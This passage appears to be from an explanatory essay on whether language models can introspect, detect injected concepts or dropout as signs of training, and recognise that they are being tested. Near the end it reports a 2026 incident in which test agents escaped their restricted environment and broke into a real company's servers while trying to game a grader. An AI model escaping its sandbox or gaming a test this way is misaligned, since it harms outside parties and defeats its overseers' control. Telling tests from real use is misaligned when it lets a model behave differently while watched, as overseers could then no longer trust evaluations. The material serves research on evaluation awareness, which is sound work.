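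When Lindsey used the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then identified the word correctly, in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. The injections also didn't make it say yes more often to unrelated questions whose usual answer was no, so they weren't simply making it more agreeable.

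The ability depended heavily on the instructions. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested it had noticed the injection. The model also often added vivid details about how the thought felt, which Lindsey warns it may have invented.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's own previous reply and asked whether it had meant to write that. The model normally called the word an accident. But if he had also injected the concept of bread into its activations before the inserted word, it tended to accept the word as intentional. Its judgement therefore depended on its earlier internal state as well as on the text. This suggests that the model has a limited ability to tell its own actions from outside interference, which the clerk needed for her experiments and gene networks lack.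 But the model is easy to fool, since Lindsey could make it claim a word that he had inserted.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) examines how models detect injections. At one setting, the open model Gemma 3 27B reported 10.8 per cent of them and raised no false alarms. Removing the direction in its activations associated with refusing requests raised the detection rate to 63.8 per cent and the false alarm rate to 7.3 per cent. So the model could already detect far more injections than it reported, perhaps because its training had taught it to deny having thoughts.

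An earlier version of Gemma that had only learned to predict text reported an injection about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. A second model became able to detect injections when engineers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, but not when they trained it only to imitate the better answers. Macar and colleagues also traced part of the mechanism. Certain features in the later layers push the model to answer no by default, and an injection activates features in earlier layers that suppress them. The model's report therefore depends on a crude check of its internal state.

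### A signal that engineers use in training

Fornasiere and colleagues ran a test involving dropout, which is more closely connected to training. This technique sets a random selection of a network's internal values to zero during training so that the network doesn't rely too much on any of them. Engineers normally turn it off afterwards. A network that could detect whether dropout was on would have a clue, independent of its input, about whether it was being trained.

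Researchers showed eight open models two sentences, applied either dropout or random noise to the activations for one of them, and asked which sentence was affected. Every model reached about 80 per cent accuracy or more at some strength of disturbance, and most reached 100 per cent. When shown a single sentence with no disturbance, no model reported one more than 12.6 per cent of the time. At the strongest settings that left the models able to answer simple questions, most reported dropout at least 66 per cent of the time and noise at least 95.9 per cent of the time. Disturbed models still mostly answered questions correctly, such as whether the sentence was in French.

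Naming the disturbance was much harder. Only two of the eight models got better at naming both dropout and noise as the strength increased. One of them, Qwen3-32B, answered "dropout" nearly every time, and even at the strongest setting it recognised noise in only 14.5 per cent of trials. When Fornasiere and colleagues used the words "masking" and "jitter" instead, it recognised noise in 86.7 per cent. They also tried 50 pairs of unrelated labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", on the two models, and none produced the same pattern. The models therefore seem to connect the disturbance with what the words mean.

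According to their developers' documentation, none of these models was trained with dropout or noise. They must have learned the words from text and matched them to a condition they had never been in, which Fornasiere and colleagues say they cannot fully explain. The models were not being trained during the experiment, and many developers no longer use dropout. The result shows that a model could detect this sign of training if it were present, but not that any model has used it to discover that it was in training.

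### Do these results contradict the theorem?

The theorem of Fields and colleagues is about the size and complete rule of a system's frames, and a model that notices a disturbance or recognises a test has not determined either. Fields and colleagues also allow for heuristic self-models learned under supervision, and the experiments are consistent with this. Macar's second model gained the ability to detect injections during one particular kind of supervised training, and all the abilities found in the experiments are partial and unreliable.

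The results fit the theorem but support it only weakly, because almost any partial success would be consistent with it. The separate claim about training mode has even less support. If training mode means only the moments when the connections change, none of these experiments tests the claim, because the units process nothing at those moments. A network could recognise training in the ordinary sense from a single sign that differs between training and use, and Anthropic's reports indicate that some models have found one.

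These models also have a great advantage over Levin's node, because they were trained on detailed descriptions of neural networks, benchmarks and AI companies, written by people who could see the larger system from outside. A model can therefore learn about the system it belongs to without introspection, just as someone can learn from a textbook that she has a liver. Similarly, people learned about evolution from fossils, breeding and other species, not by examining their own desires.

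A model that has read about how AI is trained and tested must still work out that a description applies to it at this moment. A model that correctly recognises a test has done a little of this. To find out how much that recognition depends on reading about AI, researchers could train a model on text that never mentions AI and see whether it could still tell tests from real use.

### Does recognising a test reveal what the testers want?

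An agent can recognise that it is being tested without knowing what the test is meant to measure. Li and colleagues found a similar gap in GPT-5.4. On two sets of practical tasks, the model nearly always recognised a test when asked where the interaction had come from. When asked about the motivation behind the same interactions, it almost never answered that the purpose was to measure a model.

A model can also recognise its situation without changing its behaviour much. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) summarises several recent results of this kind. In one study of 25 models, only five showed a difference of more than 1 per cent in how often they complied with requests when their situation seemed to change in this way. Another study found that models' remarks about being in a test had a limited effect on their behaviour. This could mean that the models don't know what the testers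 hope to see, or that they know and it makes no difference.

A 2026 incident shows that a test's scoring rule can differ greatly from what the testers want. Fornasiere and colleagues quote OpenAI's account of a cybersecurity test in which its agents escaped their restricted environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had recognised the test and were trying to work out how its grader awarded success so that they could pass, but the testers did not want an attack on a real company. It is unclear from the account whether the agents misunderstood what the testers wanted or were indifferent to it.

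Reading can help with this question too. In the maze with red doors, the rewards fit the goal of reaching doors and the goal of reaching red things equally well, but a language model that had read about mazes would probably guess that the engineers wanted doors. It would be relying on what people usually want, much like the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann think people share. The guess could still be wrong about a particular laboratory, whose scoring program may reward something other than its published aims.

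A model could learn what its engineers want without learning what objective it pursues. Lindsey's experiments test whether a model can detect a word such as "dust" in its activations at one moment. A mesa-objective, if the model has one, would be a lasting standard for choosing actions, and none of these experiments tests whether a model can report such a standard.
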